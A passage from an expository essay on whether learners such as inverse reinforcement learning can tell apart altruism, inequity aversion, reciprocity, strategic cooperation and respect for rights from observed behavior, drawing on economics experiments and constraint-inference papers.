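Concern for others was easier to infer in these agents than in people. The agents knew one another's intrinsic rewards, so none behaved differently after getting to know a partner. Each agent was also equally altruistic toward everyone. Villin and Dimitrakakis present these assumptions as simplifications and suggest letting altruism depend on past events.

The assumption about partners matters a lot because people treat friends and strangers differently. If A can care about B and C to different degrees, the two dinner equations have three unknowns. A may dislike cooking and have an altruism level of 0.6 toward both B and C. Or A may enjoy cooking, with $w = 1$, be indifferent to B, and dislike C enough to have an altruism level of −2.4 toward C. Both explanations fit what A does for B and for C. Adding a fourth person, D, would not show which is right, because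 A's altruism level toward D would be another unknown.

The learner also had the correct formula, because Villin and Dimitrakakis generated the behavior from intrinsic rewards and altruism levels and then had the learner estimate both. The tests show that it can estimate these quantities when no other motive is present, but not what it would infer about an agent that returned favors or refused to take what belonged to someone else.

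### Altruism is not inequity aversion

Villin and Dimitrakakis called the same $\lambda$ a "fairness level" in an earlier version of the work, *Inference of Intrinsic Rewards and Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025). Their example was a parent who plays chess badly on purpose so that a child can win. This is kind, but few people would call it fair, and the formula doesn't measure fairness as economists define it.

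Suppose A gets 5 dollars either way and chooses whether B and C get 5 dollars each or B gets 9 and C gets 1. If each person's intrinsic reward is the money they get, both options are worth $5 + 5\lambda$ to A, so no level of altruism would make A prefer the equal division. If A instead had Fehr–Schmidt preferences with the average parameters from the money games ($\alpha = 0.467$ and $\beta = 0.331$, where $\beta$ now measures dislike of being ahead), A would value the equal division at 5 and the unequal one at about 3.4.

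With only two people, an altruism level below 1 means A should keep everything, and a level above 1 means A should give everything away. *Inferring Hidden Motives* (Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, 2025) makes the same point about linear utility functions in general, and adds that a single linear term for the gap between two people's payoffs is redundant if the function already has a weight for each payoff. The gap becomes a separate motive only if being ahead and being behind have different weights, or if the function is nonlinear in some other way.

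An inequity-averse A can therefore pass for an altruist as long as A is always ahead of B. In that case the Fehr–Schmidt utility is

$$x_A - \beta(x_A - x_B) = (1-\beta)\,x_A + \beta\, x_B$$

which ranks every division in the same way as an altruism level of $\beta/(1-\beta)$, or about 0.49 at the average $\beta$. When A is behind, the same calculation gives $-\alpha/(1+\alpha)$, or about −0.32. A learner that allows A only one altruism level would see a generous person on some days and a spiteful one on others. It might settle on a value in between and treat the rest as noise.

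The learner could avoid this error if the state recorded what everyone has, but A's dislike of inequality would then count as one of A's own tastes. If A thought B deserved a larger share, a machine promoting A's welfare would treat B's gain as a benefit to A too.

### People who learn a stranger's idea of fairness

People also have to infer what others consider fair, and experiments offer some evidence about how they do it. In *Advantageous and disadvantageous inequality aversion can be taught through learning*, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had people answer ultimatum offers on behalf of a "Teacher" with scripted preferences. After each answer, participants learned whether the Teacher would have accepted the offer. Some Teachers refused only offers that gave them less than the proposer, while others also refused offers that gave them more, such as 70 cents out of a dollar.

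Zhang and colleagues compared seven models of how participants learned, and the one that best explained the learning used the Fehr–Schmidt formula. In this model, a participant works out the smallest $\alpha$ or $\beta$ that would explain each refusal and moves their estimate toward it. For example, a Teacher who refuses 70 cents must have a $\beta$ above 1.75, because $70 - 40\beta$ has to be negative. Fehr and Schmidt considered values above 1 implausible, so the participants were learning about a very unusual person.

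A $\beta$ above 1.75 also implies that the Teacher would refuse 90 cents. To test whether people make this inference, Zhang and colleagues ran a second experiment with another 200 participants, who got no feedback on the most unequal offers. Participants whose Teacher refused 70 cents still learned to refuse 90 cents on the Teacher's behalf. When they later played for themselves, their refusal rate for such offers had risen by about 12 percentage points relative to that of participants with the other Teacher. Models that learned a separate response to each offer fit the data worse.

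This is good evidence that people generalize from a stranger's refusals, but weaker evidence that they can identify a motive. Someone who had learned the rule "refuse anything unequal" would have generalized the same way. The competing models made different assumptions about how participants learn, but none gave the Teacher a motive other than inequity aversion. On three of every five trials, participants also saw how fair the Teacher considered the offer, so they weren't learning from behavior alone.

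The editors and reviewers at *eLife*, which published the study, called the evidence for its main claims incomplete. The study had no neutral Teacher for comparison, so the groups may have differed partly because some participants became less troubled by being ahead after seeing a Teacher accept such offers.

### A long list of formulas

Stanley and colleagues studied people's predictions in repeated dictator games, where the chooser picks one of two divisions. In one experiment, 83 students predicted the choices of four programmed characters. One valued both players' payoffs equally, one was selfish, one wanted the other player to get less, and one wanted less for itself. An observer could often learn little from a single choice. For example, the first three characters would all take an option that paid them 4 more and the other player 2 more. But if an option paid the chooser 2 less and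 the other player 4 more, the character that valued both payoffs equally would take it and the selfish one would not.

The students' predictions fit a model in which people hold a nearly continuous range of beliefs about someone's selfishness and altruism and revise them after each choice. Stanley and colleagues compared this model with more than 15,000 others in which people sort others into three to six types. The best of these had a prediction error of about 8,470, compared with 5,811 for the continuous model. A model given the true mix of the four characters from the start explained the students' predictions worse than random guessing did. The students apparently did not sort people into a few types, even though the experimenters had used only four characters.

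These results describe how people form beliefs about others, not how accurate those beliefs are. In simulations where the chooser's altruism was known, accuracy depended heavily on the observer's initial beliefs. After 25 rounds, the estimates of observers who began with a wide range of beliefs had a correlation of 0.79 to 0.91 with the truth. For observers who began with a narrow range, the correlation was negative. Seeing more choices does little to improve the estimates of an observer who is already confident about what people are like.

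In the other experiment, 73 students made choices that affected one another and predicted one another's choices. The payoffs varied across 625 combinations, and Stanley and colleagues compared 476 utility functions to find the best fit. The best-fitting function had separate terms for the chooser's own payoff, the other person's payoff, being behind and being ahead. They measured fit with a score that penalizes complexity, and they treat a difference of 10 as decisive. Leaving out altruism made the score worse by about 442, and treating being ahead and being behind alike made it worse by about 233. Payoffs this varied make it possible to distinguish altruism from inequity aversion, at least for a group as a whole.

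On average, the students initially expected one another to dislike being behind and not to mind being ahead. Their choices instead showed a clear dislike of being ahead and almost no dislike of being behind.

All 476 formulas depend only on who gets what. The students met the same people repeatedly, so they could return favors and settle scores, but none of the formulas could represent that. A student who took points from someone who had been mean in an earlier round would appear to want that person to have less. Many students did appear to want this, but the paper gives inconsistent figures, about 27 percent in its introduction and 51 percent in its results. Stanley and colleagues acknowledge that some of this apparent spite may have been strategic punishment. Comparing hundreds of formulas did not solve this problem, because they were all variations on a few motives.

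### Learning altruism from human players

Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Culturally-attuned AI*, applied inverse reinforcement learning to the behavior of 300 Americans, 190 of whom identified as White and 110 as Latino. Each participant played a game in which two chefs make onion soup in adjoining kitchens. The participant's onions were close to the stove and the other chef's were far away. The participant could leave an onion on a bridge between the kitchens, but this took time away from making soup. The other chef was a program that called for help whenever it passed the bridge empty-handed.

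In the first round, Latino participants shared an average of 0.24 onions per soup delivered, and White participants shared 0.14. Oliveira and colleagues trained a separate reward function on each group's play, using 18 numbers that described the state of the game, such as the chef's position and whether the other chef had an onion. On a scale where having an onion oneself is worth 1, the other chef having one was worth 0.27 in the Latino reward function and 0.08 in the White one. The Latino reward function also favored sharing more than the White one in each of six new kitchen layouts.

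The reward functions describe group averages and would be poor guides to any one person. In *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (2023), an earlier version of the study, Oliveira and colleagues report that gender, age, race and political orientation together explained only 8 percent of the variation in sharing. Men shared more than women, and they made up 48 percent of the Latino group but only 22 percent of the White group. The difference between the ethnic groups remained when the researchers controlled for gender, but they trained the reward functions without adjusting for this imbalance.

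Oliveira and colleagues chose the 18 numbers by hand, and this choice largely determined which motives the learner could find. It could find that people valued the other chef having an onion, but not that they were responding to the call for help, wanted to look generous to the researchers, or thought the other kitchen was unfairly laid out, because none of the numbers recorded the call, the audience or the two chefs' scores. Sharing also cost participants no money, since everyone received the same 2 dollars.

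The experiment gives evidence of a motive that the learner's reward function left out. In the second round, participants moved to the kitchen with the distant onions, and half of them got help from the other chef. When they all returned to the better kitchen, those who had received help shared about twice as much as before, while the others hardly changed. The learner used only the first round, and its reward function could not represent earlier help. If it had learned from the last round instead, it would probably have inferred that the people who had received help cared more about others in general.

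Oliveira and colleagues also used the learned values in a new game, in which an agent with a regular income can donate money to a poorer one. They decided by hand to treat an onion in the pot as having money oneself, and the other chef having an onion as the other agent having money. The agent with the Latino values donated more often than the one with the White values. Both tended to give when they had plenty and the other agent had run out. Their reward functions did not compare the two balances, although this pattern looks like inequity aversion. The agents gained a little whenever the other had any money at all and lost a point when they had none themselves, so the best time to give was when they had money and the other had none.

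No people played the donation game, but Oliveira and colleagues suggest testing whether Latino and White participants would differ in it as the agents did. The test could also help identify the motive if it included cases where the other player is much poorer but still has some money. A person who dislikes being ahead has a reason to give in those cases, while an agent with the learned values has little immediate reason to.

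## Can reciprocity be told apart from strategy and from concern for outcomes?

The people who shared more onions after receiving help may have been returning a favor, which is reciprocity. They may also have shared strategically because they expected to need help again, or they may have felt that the help had put them ahead and wanted to even things up, which is a concern for outcomes.

### A selfish player returns favors too

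Suppose A and B play a prisoner's dilemma every week. Each earns 3 dollars if both cooperate and 1 dollar if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 5 dollars and the other gets nothing. If they played only once, a selfish A would defect, because defecting earns 2 dollars more if B cooperates and 1 dollar more if B defects.

Now suppose B will cooperate every week until A defects, and never again after that. By defecting, A gains 2 dollars this week (5 instead of 3) and loses 2 dollars in every later week (1 instead of 3). If A's weekly discount factor is $\gamma$, the later losses are worth

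$$2\gamma + 2\gamma^2 + 2\gamma^3 + \dots = \frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

today. This equals the gain of 2 dollars when $\gamma$ is 0.5. At 0.6 the losses come to 3 dollars, so A cooperates, and at 0.4 they come to only 1.33, so A defects. A selfish player who values next week at half of this week or more can therefore cooperate indefinitely, and so can a selfish B if A makes the same threat. The discount factor can also include the chance that the relationship ends. If A is perfectly patient but each week has a 40 percent chance of being the last, $\gamma$ is 0.6.

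A would cooperate as long as B does and stop if B defects. Someone who is grateful for cooperation and resents defection would do the same, so even A's response to a defection would not reveal whether A is acting from strategy or reciprocity. A learner that considers only the current week's money would infer that A is generous, because A gives up 2 dollars every week.

Selfish and reciprocal motives can lead to different behavior when A knows that the relationship is ending. A selfish A then has no reason to cooperate, while a reciprocal A still wants to repay B. But a reciprocal A may also defect in the last round because A expects B to defect. The observer therefore needs to see what A does after B has already cooperated.

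### What happens in the last round

Reuben and Suetens (2012), in *Revisiting strategic versus non-strategic cooperation*, designed an experiment around this idea. Pairs of people played a prisoner's dilemma that had a 60 percent chance of continuing after each round. In every round, the second player said in advance how they would respond to cooperation and to defection, both if the round was the last and if it was not. The payoffs were 33, 22, 15 and 10 points, which put the critical discount factor at (33 − 22) / (33 − 15), or about 0.61. This is just above the 0.6 probability of continuing, so players who knew that everyone was selfish had no reason to cooperate. A selfish second player could still gain by cooperating if a few first players were truly reciprocal, and under simplifying assumptions, fewer than 3 in 100 would be enough.

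The second players defected whatever happened in 44 percent of their answers. In 33 percent, they returned cooperation except in the last round, which Reuben and Suetens call reputation building. They returned cooperation and punished defection in every round, including the last, in only 6 percent. Without the separate question about the last round, 31 percent of the answers would have looked like simple reciprocity. Of those answers, 64 percent were reputation building and 12 percent were reciprocity that continued in the last round.

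These figures come from 30 people who played second, so 6 percent is about two people. Cooperating also required a large sacrifice. In the last round, second players had to give up 11 points to give the other player 12 more, and 21 percent did so. In Blanco and colleagues' one-shot game, where returning cooperation required a much smaller sacrifice, 38 percent returned it. The share of people who look reciprocal probably depends on how much they have to give up.

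Cabral, Ozbay and Schotter (2011), in *Intrinsic and Instrumental Reciprocity*, reached a similar conclusion with a different game. In each round a computer drew a payoff for each of two players, and both got nothing unless both approved. Sometimes one player would lose points and the other would gain more than the first lost, so the first player's approval was a favor. When players had a new partner for each game and knew that a round was the last, they approved 11 percent of the draws in which they would lose points, compared with 19 percent in earlier rounds. Approval did not drop in this way when the same two people stayed together for the next game.

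Researchers can also use the game to classify individuals. In theory, a selfish player who hopes for favors in return will accept any loss up to a fixed limit, however much the partner gains. An altruist will accept a larger loss when the partner gains more, and a reciprocal player will accept a larger loss for a partner who has been kind. Of 132 people, 98 responded only to their own payoff, and 26 also responded to their partner's. The partner's past kindness had a statistically significant effect in 5 of 121 individual analyses, about as many as chance would produce.

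Kindness may have mattered indirectly, since people whose partners had been kinder in the first five games tended to accept larger losses in the last five. Cabral and colleagues kept their main conclusion in the version they published in 2014, but added that past kindness affects behavior in "a more subtle way".

However, players who stop cooperating in the last round are not necessarily selfish. In *Instrumental Reciprocity as an Error*, Reuben and Suetens (2018) designed games in which returning cooperation only while the game continues is a mistake for anyone trying to maximize their earnings, whatever they believe about the other player. It was still one of the most common ways people cooperated. A learner that assumed these players were maximizing their earnings would have misinterpreted their behavior, even though they stopped cooperating when a selfish player would be expected to.

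People seem to care whether a favor is strategic or sincere. *You always meet twice* describes an experiment in which pairs played a trust game twice. Some knew from the start that there would be a second game. Others did not, so their behavior in the first game could not have been an investment in the second. The paper reports that people expected strategic favors and rewarded sincere ones.

### The same offer from a different menu

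Last-round play can rule out strategy, but it can't distinguish reciprocity from a concern for outcomes. Suppose B has cooperated in the last week of the game above. A can cooperate too, for 3 dollars each, or defect and get 5 while B gets nothing. Under the Fehr–Schmidt formula, defecting is worth $5 - 5\beta$ to A, so if $\beta$ is above 0.4, A cooperates without considering whether B was kind. If B has defected, the same A defects too, because cooperating would leave A with nothing and B with 5. A therefore makes the same choices as someone who rewards cooperation and punishes defection.

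An experiment that separates these motives has to keep the outcomes the same and change how they came about. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003), in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior*, did this with four small ultimatum games. In each game the proposer could offer to keep 8 and give the responder 2 (written 8/2), and only the proposer's other option differed between games. The last column of the table comes from a separate questionnaire, in which 111 students in Zurich rated the kindness of an 8/2 division on a scale from −100 to 100.

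| Proposer's other option | Responders who refused 8/2 | Kindness rating of 8/2 with a similar menu |
|---|---|---|
| 5/5 | 44% | −70.6 |
| 2/8 | 27% | −47.7 |
| None (8/2 was the only offer) | 18% | −31.5 |
| 10/0 | 9% | −9.1 |

No utility function over final payoffs can fit these refusal rates. A responder who faces an 8/2 offer has the same choice in every game: accept, which gives the proposer 8 and the responder 2, or refuse, which gives both nothing. The option the proposer passed up doesn't change the value of either result, so someone who cares only about final payoffs should make the same choice in all four games. Adding Boltzmann noise doesn't help, because the difference in value between accepting and refusing is the same in every game, and so the predicted refusal rate is too. This applies to inequity aversion at any $\alpha$ and $\beta$, altruism, concern for the worst-off, and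 any other formula that takes only the final payoffs as input.

Outcomes still matter, since 18 percent refused even when the proposer had no choice and so could not be blamed. But most of the refusals in the first game depended on the proposer having turned down an equal split.

*A theory of reciprocity* (Falk and Fischbacher, 2006) reports a questionnaire that helps explain the order. People judged 8/2 harshly when the proposer could have chosen 5/5, and less harshly when the only more generous option was 2/8, since a proposer can hardly be blamed for not wanting to keep only 2. They hardly minded 8/2 when no more generous offer was possible. Their judgments of generous offers also depended on the alternatives. A proposer who gave away 8 and kept 2 scored 62 when every division was possible, but only about 41 when there was no other option or when the other options were even more generous.

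Falk and Fischbacher turned these judgments into a formula. The kindness of an act is the recipient's payoff minus the other person's, multiplied by an intention factor between 0 and 1. For an 8/2 offer, the difference is −6. If the proposer could have offered 5/5, the factor is 1, so the kindness is also −6. If the proposer could not have offered more, the factor is lower, and if it were 0.3, the kindness would be −1.8. In the simple version, the factor is the same whether 8/2 was the only possible offer or the alternative was 10/0, so that version does not explain the difference between 18 and 9 percent.

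Fehr and Schmidt's handbook chapter *Experimental Evidence and New Theories* describes another test by Falk and colleagues. In the usual ultimatum game, 56 percent of responders refused an 8/2 split when the proposer could have offered 5/5. In a second version, refusing took 2 away from each player, so the result was 6/0 instead of 0/0. Refusing left the gap at 6, so an inequity-averse responder should have accepted and kept the 2, but 19 percent still refused. About a third of the refusals in the usual game could therefore reflect a wish to punish that is unrelated to narrowing the gap.

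Punishing an unkind act is also hard to distinguish from disliking an unkind person. In a model by the economist David Levine, people treat others better or worse depending on how altruistic or spiteful they seem. Choosing 8/2 over 5/5 suggests bad character as well as bad intent, so both accounts predict more refusals. If the responder wanted to punish the offer, a machine acting for them could treat the matter as settled after refusing it, but if they dislike the proposer, they may also want the machine to treat the proposer worse in later dealings.

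### Kindness is harder to detect than unkindness

Experimenters can also remove intentions by letting a random device choose the first player's move. Fehr and Charness describe an experiment by Theo Offerman in which the first player's move either helped or hurt the second, who could then give up 1 unit to raise or lower the first player's payoff by 4. After a hurtful move, 83 percent lowered the first player's payoff if that player had chosen the move, compared with 17 percent if a random device had. After a helpful move, 75 percent raised the payoff if the first player had chosen it and 50 percent if the device had, a difference that could easily be due to chance with only 12 observations.

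Other results on kindness are mixed. James Cox compared a trust game, in which the first player had chosen to hand over money, with a dictator game that started from the same amounts. People gave back about a third more in the trust game, so intentions mattered. But a learner that attributed everything they gave back to gratitude would have been wrong about most of it. In another experiment that Fehr and Schmidt review, two thirds of second players responded kindly when the first player had chosen to be kind, and one third did when the first player had been forced to be. In an experiment by Bolton, Brandts and Ockenfels, intentions made no difference to rewards. Fehr and Charness think its complicated table of payoffs probably kept people from seeing any move as kind.

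Kube, Maréchal and Puppe found something similar at work. When they hired people for a job with a projected wage of 15 euros an hour and then paid 10, productivity fell by 21 percent. Paying 20 instead had hardly any effect. In another of their experiments, an unexpected 7 euros raised productivity by about 5 percent, while a thermos bottle worth 7 euros raised it by about 25 percent. A learner that recorded only the value of the gift would infer from the thermos data that workers were reciprocal, and from the cash data that they were nearly indifferent.

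### When kindness depends on beliefs

Matthew Rabin proposed the first formal model of reciprocity based on intentions in 1993. In the form Fehr and Charness give it, A's utility is

$$U_A = x_A + \rho\, \tilde f_B\, f_A$$

where $x_A$ is A's own payoff, $f_A$ is how kind A is to B, $\tilde f_B$ is how kind A believes B is being to A, and $\rho$ is the weight A puts on reciprocity. Kindness is positive and unkindness negative, so A gains by matching B. Suppose $\rho$ is 4 and A believes that B's kindness is −0.5. An unkind response of −0.5 adds 1 to A's utility and a kind response of 0.5 subtracts 1, so A will give up as much as 2 dollars to be unkind. If A believed that B's kindness was 0.5, A would give up as much as 2 dollars to be kind.

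B's kindness depends on what B thought the choice would do for A, and that depends on what B expected A to do. Rabin's model covers only games in which two people move at the same time. Martin Dufwenberg and Georg Kirchsteiger extended it to games in which any number of people move in turn and can revise their views of one another. Their version can explain why people cooperate after seeing others cooperate, which Rabin's cannot.

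Fehr and Schmidt use the old "Battle of the Sexes" example to show how much beliefs can matter. A prefers boxing and B prefers ballet, but each would rather go out together than alone. Going to boxing together is worth 2 to A and 1 to B, going to ballet together is worth 1 to A and 2 to B, and going to different places is worth nothing to either. They can't talk beforehand, and both go to boxing.

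If B expected A to be at boxing, B gave up ballet to keep A company. That was kind, because going to ballet would have left A with 0 instead of 2. If B expected A to be at the ballet, B went to boxing to leave A alone with 0 instead of 1, and was willing to lose 2 to do it. That was unkind, and it failed only because A went to boxing too. In both cases, an observer would see the same people make the same choices from the same options, with the same result. But if A knows what B was thinking, A has a reason to thank B in the first case and to resent B in the second.

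An experiment by Kagel, Kim and Moser produced a real version of this. Pairs bargained over 100 chips, and in one treatment each chip was worth three times as much money to the proposer as to the responder. An equal division of the money would have given the responder 75 chips. Responders knew whether the proposer was aware of the different values, and they refused unequal divisions of the money much more often when the proposer was aware. The two cases could have the same chips, payoffs and possible offers, and differ only in whether the proposer knew that the offer was unequal.

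Beliefs also matter for promises. Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg proposed that people feel guilty when they give someone less than they think that person expects. In their trust games, some players could send a message before playing. People who promised to return money were more likely to do so than people who had no chance to send a message, even though there was no penalty for breaking a promise. Guilt may explain why A gives B 4 dollars if A thinks B is counting on 4, but not if A thinks B expects nothing.

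Belief-dependent motives are especially hard to infer from behavior. In Rabin's formula, A's response depends on $\rho$ multiplied by $\tilde f_B$, A's belief about B's kindness, so doubling one and halving the other leaves the response unchanged. An A with a $\rho$ of 4 who believes B's kindness was −0.5 behaves just like an A with a $\rho$ of 8 who believes it was −0.25. But if both learned that it was really 0.5, the first would give up as much as 2 dollars to be kind in return and the second as much as 4.

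The models can also allow several outcomes for the same people. In the mini-ultimatum game with 5/5 as the alternative, Rabin's model permits an outcome in which the proposer offers 8/2 knowing that the responder will refuse, and the responder refuses because the offer was hostile. Fehr and Charness find this implausible because the proposer gains nothing by it. Since the same motives can be consistent with quite different behavior, a refusal gives a learner weaker evidence about $\rho$ than it appears to.

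### Asking people what they thought

Experimenters can separate A's reciprocity from A's view of B by measuring that view directly, but Fehr and Charness complain that few have done so. Most decided for themselves which acts were kind, so if participants did not respond to an act, nobody could tell whether they lacked reciprocity or did not see the act as kind.

In a field experiment, Gneezy and List advertised a six-hour job at about 12 dollars an hour and unexpectedly paid some of the workers 20. In the first 90 minutes the better-paid workers produced 27 percent more than the others, but by the afternoon the difference had almost disappeared. Gneezy and List concluded that reciprocity is weak and short-lived. But the going rate was about 8.50 dollars, so the workers may already have considered 12 dollars generous or thought the advertisement was a mistake.

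Cohn, Fehr and Goette asked workers how fair they considered their pay, and measured each worker's tendency to reciprocate in a separate laboratory experiment. A raise increased effort only among workers who saw it as making their pay fairer and who had reciprocated in the laboratory. An observer with only the wage and output records would have grouped workers who felt they were getting no more than their due with workers who never return favors. A further raise might not change either group's effort, but an apology for past underpayment or a clearly well-meant gift could affect them differently.

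Offerman asked his participants about their emotions. They felt much worse after deliberate harm than after accidental harm, but they felt about equally good whether help was deliberate or accidental. Those with stronger feelings were also more likely to punish or reward. This difference in feelings may be one reason why kindness had less effect than unkindness.

### What the learner would have to record

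Suppose B helped A move house last month and now needs the same help, a week before emigrating. The machine that runs A's calendar has to decide whether to offer A's Saturday. If A returns favors for strategic reasons, A has little reason to help, because B is leaving. If A dislikes unequal outcomes, the answer depends on which of them is better off. If A is reciprocal, A will probably want to help, unless B had no choice about helping A or expected A to pay.

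To make these distinctions, the machine would need three kinds of information about past favors, besides who did what for whom. The first is what options B had, including the ones B turned down, which records of behavior usually omit. The second is what A and B believed at the time about each other's plans and about what each act would do. The third is whether they expected to meet again, which matters more than whether they actually did. In the experiment by Cabral and colleagues, people with changing partners approved 16 percent of the losing draws in an unannounced last round, compared with 11 percent in a round they knew to be the last.

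Some of this evidence is easy to find. A lease or a plane ticket shows when a relationship is likely to end, and a message from B may mention what B gave up to help. A's beliefs are harder to determine, and A's own account of them may be unreliable. Without such evidence, the machine could still learn that A usually repays favors, but mostly from relationships that were going to continue, whereas A's relationship with B is about to end.

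## Can respect for rights be told apart from a strong preference?

Suppose A minds B's shop every Saturday, alone with an open till, and never takes any money. Inequity aversion may not explain this, because A may be much poorer than B, so a small theft would make them more equal. Reciprocity may not explain it either, since B may never have done A a favor. A may simply think the money belongs to B.

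### What a right is

A right of this kind has three features. Another person holds a claim, here B's claim to the money. That person can waive the claim, so if B tells A to take 20 dollars for lunch, A does nothing wrong by taking it. And the claim isn't easily outweighed by gains, so A can't justify taking the 20 dollars just by pointing out that A would enjoy the money more than B would.

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick described rights as *side constraints*, which limit how A may pursue A's goals and are not themselves goals. He contrasted this view with the goal of minimizing the total number of rights violations. The two conflict when one violation would prevent several others. In one of his examples, a mob enraged by a crime will kill and burn its way through part of a town unless someone punishes a person known to be innocent. Someone who wants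 to minimize violations has a reason to punish the innocent person, while someone who accepts a side constraint will refuse, even though the mob will then violate many more people's rights. An observer who has only seen A leave B's till alone can't tell which view A holds.

On more moderate views, a large enough gain overrides a right. A might think it permissible to take 200 dollars from the till for medicine that would save a stranger's life. Nozick himself left open whether side constraints can be violated to prevent a catastrophe. Such views are common. In *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, D'Alessandro writes that deontology, the family of moral theories built on duties and constraints, is perhaps the most popular moral theory among both professional ethicists and the general public.

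### A clean record gives only a lower bound

Suppose A minds a till and never steals from it, and let G be the largest gain A has passed up by not stealing. If A never makes mistakes, this record shows that A's aversion to stealing outweighs G, but not by how much. If the till never holds more than 200 dollars, A will behave the same way whether the aversion is equivalent to 201 dollars, equivalent to a million dollars, or an absolute constraint.

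One might hope that occasional lapses would reveal the size of the penalty. Under Boltzmann rationality with $\beta = 1$, if the penalty exceeds the gain by $m$, the probability of a theft at each opportunity is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{m}}$$

When $m$ is 10, the chance of theft at each opportunity is about one in 22,000. A person with one opportunity a day would steal about once in 60 years, and an observer who watched 22,000 opportunities would have a 37 percent chance of seeing no theft. The table shows what an observer can conclude with 95 percent confidence from a record with no thefts.

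| Honest choices in a row | The penalty exceeds the gain by at least |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 5.8 |
| 10,000 | 8.1 |

Ten times as much evidence raises the lower bound on $m$ by only 2.3, and no number of honest choices sets an upper bound. An absolute constraint always fits an unbroken record of honesty better than a finite penalty does, but after 22,000 honest choices it fits only 2.7 times as well as a penalty with an $m$ of 10. A learner's conclusion will therefore depend heavily on its starting assumptions. A single deliberate theft would rule out an absolute constraint, but what looks like theft may be A miscounting the change.

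The difference between a strong preference and an absolute constraint matters once larger gains become possible. Suppose that, in units where $\beta = 1$, A has never been able to gain more than 2 by stealing from the till. A machine acting for A then finds a way to take something from B that is worth 30 to A. If A's aversion to stealing is a finite penalty of 12, the machine serves A by taking it. If A accepts an absolute constraint against stealing, the machine would be doing something that A would never do.

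A moderate view of rights can look like a finite penalty too, but the two can be told apart by varying the kind of gain. Suppose A would take 200 dollars from the till to save a stranger's life, but not to buy a lottery ticket certain to win A a million dollars. If a fixed penalty explained both choices, saving the stranger would have to matter more to A than avoiding the penalty, and avoiding the penalty more than gaining a million dollars. A would then have to prefer saving the stranger to receiving a million dollars honestly. If A would choose the million instead, no fixed penalty fits all three choices. A learner could represent them by making the penalty depend on the reason for the theft, but it would rarely see anyone face such choices.

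### Law, punishment and reputation

A selfish person may also leave the till alone. If it holds 200 dollars and getting caught would cost A 3,000 dollars in fines and lost wages, stealing loses money on average whenever the chance of getting caught is above about 7 percent. A may also hold back because A wants B's recommendation for a better job. A learner that left out these consequences would wrongly attribute A's restraint to respect for B's rights.

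One test is to change the chance of getting caught. A selfish A starts stealing when that chance falls below 7 percent, while an A who respects B's claim does not. This resembles what the psychologist Tom Tyler means by the legitimacy of a law, which Chen and Schonger (2022), in *Social preferences or sacred values?*, describe as its power to motivate obedience whatever the likelihood of reward or punishment. But a machine can learn only from recorded behavior, and knowing about the recording may itself deter A. Even if A stays honest with no chance of getting caught, the reason may be a strong distaste for stealing that has nothing to do with B's claim.

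### Inferring what a person treats as forbidden

*Inverse constrained reinforcement learning* looks for prohibitions directly. It usually takes the reward function as known and infers forbidden states or actions from profitable things that people never do. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from a Boltzmann model of whole histories:

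$$P(\xi) = \frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{Z(C)} \ \text{ if } C \text{ allows } \xi, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

Here $\xi$ is a history, $R(\xi)$ is its total reward, $C$ is the set of forbidden actions and states, and $Z(C)$ is the sum of $e^{R(\xi)}$ over the histories that $C$ allows. Forbidding a history that nobody followed removes its term from $Z(C)$, which raises the probability of every history people did follow. The method searches for the prohibition that removes the most probability without ruling out any observed behavior.

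Suppose A's shortest way to work crosses B's lawn, and the shortcut is worth 3 more to A than the street. With no prohibition, we would expect A to cross the lawn on 95 percent of days. The probability that A takes the street ten days in a row is about 6 in 100 trillion without a prohibition and 1 with it, so if this happens, the method infers that the lawn is off limits. But a penalty of 13 for stepping on the lawn would give the same ten days a probability of 99.95 percent, and the method infers a prohibition instead because its search includes no penalties.

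Scobee and Sastry tested the method on a simulated 9-by-9 grid with 100 recorded journeys. The prohibitions it found were real, but it missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because hardly anyone heading for the goal would have wanted to make that move. Similarly, if A has never had a reason to read B's diary, A's behavior can't show whether A would respect B's right to privacy, even if A has been honest in other situations for years.

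In another test, the experimenters first learned a reward function from walks through an empty space, then had 16 volunteers walk around an obstacle on the floor. The method detected the obstacle, but it missed some blocked squares and wrongly marked three others as blocked. A right doesn't physically block anyone as an obstacle does, but Scobee and Sastry deliberately use one definition of a constraint for both. Their examples of constraints on a car include a legal speed limit and the engine's maximum acceleration. A learner that saw A avoid the lawn could not tell whether A was respecting B's right or couldn't climb a hedge in the way.

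The method's results also depend on how many prohibitions it may add. Without a limit, the best explanation would be that everything nobody did is forbidden. Scobee and Sastry therefore add prohibitions one at a time and stop when another would improve the fit too little. The 2026 paper *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* points out that different sets of constraints may explain the same behavior, and that finding the smallest set is computationally intractable, so researchers use approximations like Scobee and Sastry's. Preferring the smallest set is a sensible way to avoid inventing prohibitions, but people may recognize more rights than are needed to explain their behavior.

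Finding the smallest set of constraints also wouldn't be enough if the learner were wrong about the reward. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that different combinations of rewards and constraints can account for the same demonstrations, which is why these methods generally assume the reward is observable. If A avoids the lawn because A hates wet shoes, and the learner's reward function leaves this out, the learner will conclude that A considers the lawn forbidden.

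Rights that can be waived pose a further difficulty. Scobee and Sastry's method can learn a constraint only if every demonstration respects it, a requirement they hope to relax. If A crosses the lawn even once at B's invitation, the method cannot learn the prohibition on crossing unless the state description includes the invitation.

### The limit and its surroundings

Even flawless behavior can lead a learner to infer the wrong prohibition. Qadri, Swamy and colleagues (2025), in *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube*, consider a driver who must not hit a tree. The driver must also avoid every state from which a crash has become inevitable, such as heading for the tree at high speed from a few meters away. Any plan that avoids hitting the tree also avoids those states, so the best safe plans are the same whether the prohibition covers only hitting the tree or those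 states too. Safe demonstrations therefore can't show which prohibition the driver has in mind.

Qadri and colleagues prove that, under idealized conditions, the learner recovers the larger set of states, where failure is inevitable. That set depends on the car, and would shrink with better brakes or grow with worse ones.

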